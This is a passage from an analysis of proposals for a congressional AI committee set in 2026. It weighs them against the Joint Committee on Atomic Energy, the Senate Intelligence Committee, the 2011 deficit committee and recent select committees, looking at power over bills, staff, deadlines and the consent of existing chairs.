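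Chairs can also fairly argue that a new committee would take time to set up. It would need a founding resolution, members, a budget, staff and rooms for reading classified material. Cantwell could call a hearing in the first weeks of January with staff who have worked on AI for years.

Some future chairs might not resist. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, supported Van Hollen's campaign. Sanders is in line to lead the health, education and labour committee and Merkley the budget committee, and both committees would have less to lose than Commerce.

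### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress's response to the atomic bomb began with a select committee. In October 1945, two months after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Senate set up a special committee with the power to write legislation, chaired by Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat in his first year as a senator. Less than ten months later, on 1 August 1946, President Truman signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act. The act put atomic energy under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created a joint committee to oversee it.

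The joint committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. Its powers were unusual:

- Congress referred to it all bills relating primarily to the commission or to the development, use or control of atomic energy.
- Its members reported those bills to their own chambers, so the House and Senate could start from the same text.
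- The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".
- It could issue subpoenas and hire its own staff.

No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had this power over bills. The four that exist today, on taxation, the economy, printing and the Library of Congress, cannot send bills to the floor.

The committee used its powers to push the executive branch to act. Its leaders pressed Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb and supported Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who built the nuclear submarine fleet, when parts of the Navy did not. It wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own and operate nuclear reactors. *Government of the Atom* (1963), by Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, called it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

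The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sometimes lost floor votes, as in 1956, when the House rejected a bill, backed by the committee's Democrats, that would have had the government build reactors itself. But the committee rarely faced a competing proposal, because no other committee had jurisdiction and few other members of Congress had access to the secret information.

Critics' main complaint about the same arrangement was that the committee was responsible both for promoting nuclear power and for checking its safety, and increasingly acted as an advocate. In 1957 it produced the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, of which the government would cover $500 million. A government study published that year estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. The cap served its purpose, since companies probably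 would not have built reactors without it, but it also left the public to bear most of the risk of the worst accident.

The committee did not always side with the industry. Two of its leading members, Clinton Anderson and Chet Holifield, were angry that the Atomic Energy Commission had withheld its safety advisers' doubts about a reactor near Detroit. As a result, the 1957 act also made the advisers' reports public and required hearings before the commission licensed a reactor.

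By the early 1970s, scientists inside and outside the commission were questioning whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work, and environmental groups distrusted the commission and the joint committee that oversaw it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and divided its work between a safety regulator and a research agency, which left the joint committee without a single agency to oversee. Several of the committee's senior members left Congress, and in January 1977 the House took away the committee's power over bills and gave nuclear subjects to several standing committees. The Senate did much the same, and Congress formally abolished the joint committee later that year.

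### How well the atomic model fits AI

In 1946 the government owned the bomb, the uranium and the laboratories. One agency knew nearly everything about them, and Congress could order it to keep one committee informed. Today private companies build the most advanced AI, and at least half a dozen departments deal with some part of it. To copy the "fully and currently informed" rule, Congress would have to place the duty on the companies. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would be a step towards that, though the reports would go to the Commerce Department.

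The wording of the 1946 law would also cause trouble. Few bills outside weapons and power concerned the "use" of atomic energy at the time, but almost every committee now has bills on the use of AI. Van Hollen himself observes that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. That supports creating a committee to bring members together, but it is a poor reason to give that committee sole power over AI bills, because it would end up writing rules on medical devices, lending, copyright and schools.

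A committee with a narrower subject would avoid much of this overlap. No committee currently has clear jurisdiction over the development of the most advanced models, including automated AI research. A new committee could oversee it without touching the Judiciary Committee's work on copyright or the Banking Committee's work on lending. This would also fit the sector-by-sector approach of the 2024 House task force.

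The danger of growing too close to the industry is at least as great with AI as it was with nuclear power. AI companies already spend heavily on lobbying and elections, and a single committee would let them concentrate that effort in one place. When several committees share a subject, a sceptical chair can still hold a hearing that the others would rather avoid. Slotkin's call for a pause is far from an industry position, but she would not choose the committee's members, who would also change over time.

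### The Senate Intelligence Committee

The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in May 1976, by 72 votes to 22, after an investigation led by Frank Church exposed illegal surveillance at home and plots to assassinate foreign leaders. Despite its name, the committee is permanent, and it can send bills to the floor.

The Senate had to win over the chairs who already oversaw the intelligence agencies, so the resolution that created its intelligence committee reserves seats for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees. Other committees can ask to review a bill that touches their subjects, but only for a limited time. The majority has just one more seat than the minority, and a vice chair from the minority leads the committee when the chair is absent.

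In 1978 the committee helped pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required a special court's approval for much domestic spying on foreign agents. It also writes a yearly bill authorising the agencies' work. Congress passed no such bill for several years in the late 2000s but has passed one in most years since, often as part of the defence law. With support from both parties, the committee completed a five-volume report in 2020 on Russian interference in the 2016 election.

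The Senate Intelligence Committee has also had failures. It did not catch the errors in the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, and the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional", partly because other committees had kept control of the money. The Senate won the consent of the existing committees' chairs by leaving them some of their power, which weakened the new committee. But it has lasted 50 years, and the Senate might never have created it without the chairs' consent.

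### The deficit committee of 2011

The joint committee that failed to reach a debt agreement in 2011 had more formal power than any of the proposed AI committees would have. Its 12 members included Van Hollen and Rob Portman, and Portman later co-founded the Senate AI Caucus.

Congress gave the committee until 23 November, less than four months after creating it. Any plan that seven members supported would have gone to both chambers for a vote by 23 December, with no amendments and no 60-vote requirement in the Senate. Other committees could send suggestions by mid-October. Three powerful chairs sat on the joint committee, so it also had their consent. On 21 November the co-chairs announced that it had failed.

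The procedure could not make the parties agree on taxes. The automatic cuts, meant to frighten both sides into a deal, were also easier to accept than a compromise because they would not begin until 2013 and members hoped to change them before then. Congress later softened them.

On AI, the closest equivalent to the tax dispute is preemption. A joint committee with a guaranteed vote could offer strict federal duties in return for limits on state laws, and members could not amend the package on the floor. This would be an advantage over the standing committees. But if neither party prefers the package to the status quo, the joint committee would fail as the 2011 one did.

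### Committees without power over bills

The House select committee on climate change shows what a select committee can do when it cannot write bills. Speaker Nancy Pelosi proposed the committee in 2007. John Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected, and Pelosi agreed that the new committee would not write legislation. Under its chairman, Ed Markey, the select committee held many hearings, but Energy and Commerce wrote the climate bill that the House passed in 2009 and the Senate never took up. Republicans closed the select committee when they took over the House in 2011.

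The House created its select committee on competition with China in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. It also had no power over bills. In March 2024 its chair, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or face a ban. Energy and Commerce approved it two days later by 50 votes to none, and it became law in April. The select committee had prepared the text and the agreement between the parties, but it relied on a willing standing committee to advance the bill. The White House also supported the bill, and concern about China already united most members.

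The table compares these committees with the two that Slotkin's and Van Hollen's proposals most resemble.

| Committee | Could it send bills to the floor? | Did existing chairs accept it? | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1977 | Yes, and it alone handled the subject | For about 30 years | None | Wrote the main nuclear laws, then lost its independence in the eyes of critics |
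| Senate Intelligence, since 1976 | Yes, but others can review its bills | Yes, after the Senate guaranteed them seats and review | A yearly bill | Intelligence laws in most years |
| House climate committee, 2007–2011 | No | Only on that condition | None | Another committee wrote the bill, which died in the Senate |
| Joint deficit committee, 2011 | Yes, with a guaranteed vote | Yes, and three were members | Under four months | No agreement |
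| House China committee, since 2023 | No | Yes | None | TikTok law, through Energy and Commerce |

### Which features matter

Power over bills matters most when the existing committees are slow or divided, as they are on AI safety in 2026. A committee that can only recommend depends on another chair's goodwill. The China committee had that goodwill, but an AI committee under Gallego's design might not, because Cantwell and Heinrich have their own bills to promote. It would also add another report to the many that already exist on the subject.

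Staff may matter almost as much. Members of a joint committee would keep their other assignments, so aides would do most of the technical work. The Joint Committee on Taxation cannot report a bill, but it has constant influence because its economists and lawyers estimate the revenue effects of tax bills for both chambers. Similar specialists who could read companies' safety reports and judge their tests would be useful to every committee that deals with AI. They would provide some of the expertise that Van Hollen hopes to get from a new Office of Technology Assessment. Only Hickenlooper directly raises the question of resources, and he gives no figure.

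A deadline helps only if something happens when it passes. The 2011 committee had strict deadlines and still announced that it had failed. For AI, a sensible deadline would fall well before the 2028 campaign, perhaps at the end of 2027. A guaranteed vote would add more pressure than a deadline alone and would avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold. But senators are protective of that rule, and Republicans would have little reason to waive it for a committee that Democrats had designed.

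The other features are unlikely to appear without the consent of existing chairs, who have influence over the resolution that creates a committee and can keep their own bills out of it. The intelligence committee's structure is a workable compromise. It reserves seats for members of the affected committees, gives those committees a short period to review bills, and has nearly equal numbers from each party. A similar AI committee could handle rules for developers of the most advanced models, while Commerce, Judiciary, Energy and Armed Services kept other AI issues and supplied some of its members.

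Democrats could not create such a committee on their own in January. The Senate can create a select committee by resolution, without the House or the president, but Democrats would be at least four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. A joint committee would need the approval of both chambers, and if Congress created it by statute, as it did in 1946, it would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected the Trump administration to strongly resist the Democrats' AI agenda.

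Some Republicans might agree to a committee more readily than to a law. Rand Paul's support would bring a select committee closer to 60 votes, but he wanted the committee he proposed in September to study superintelligence. Republicans who want to avoid new rules could accept a committee if it had no power over bills, much as Dingell did in 2007.
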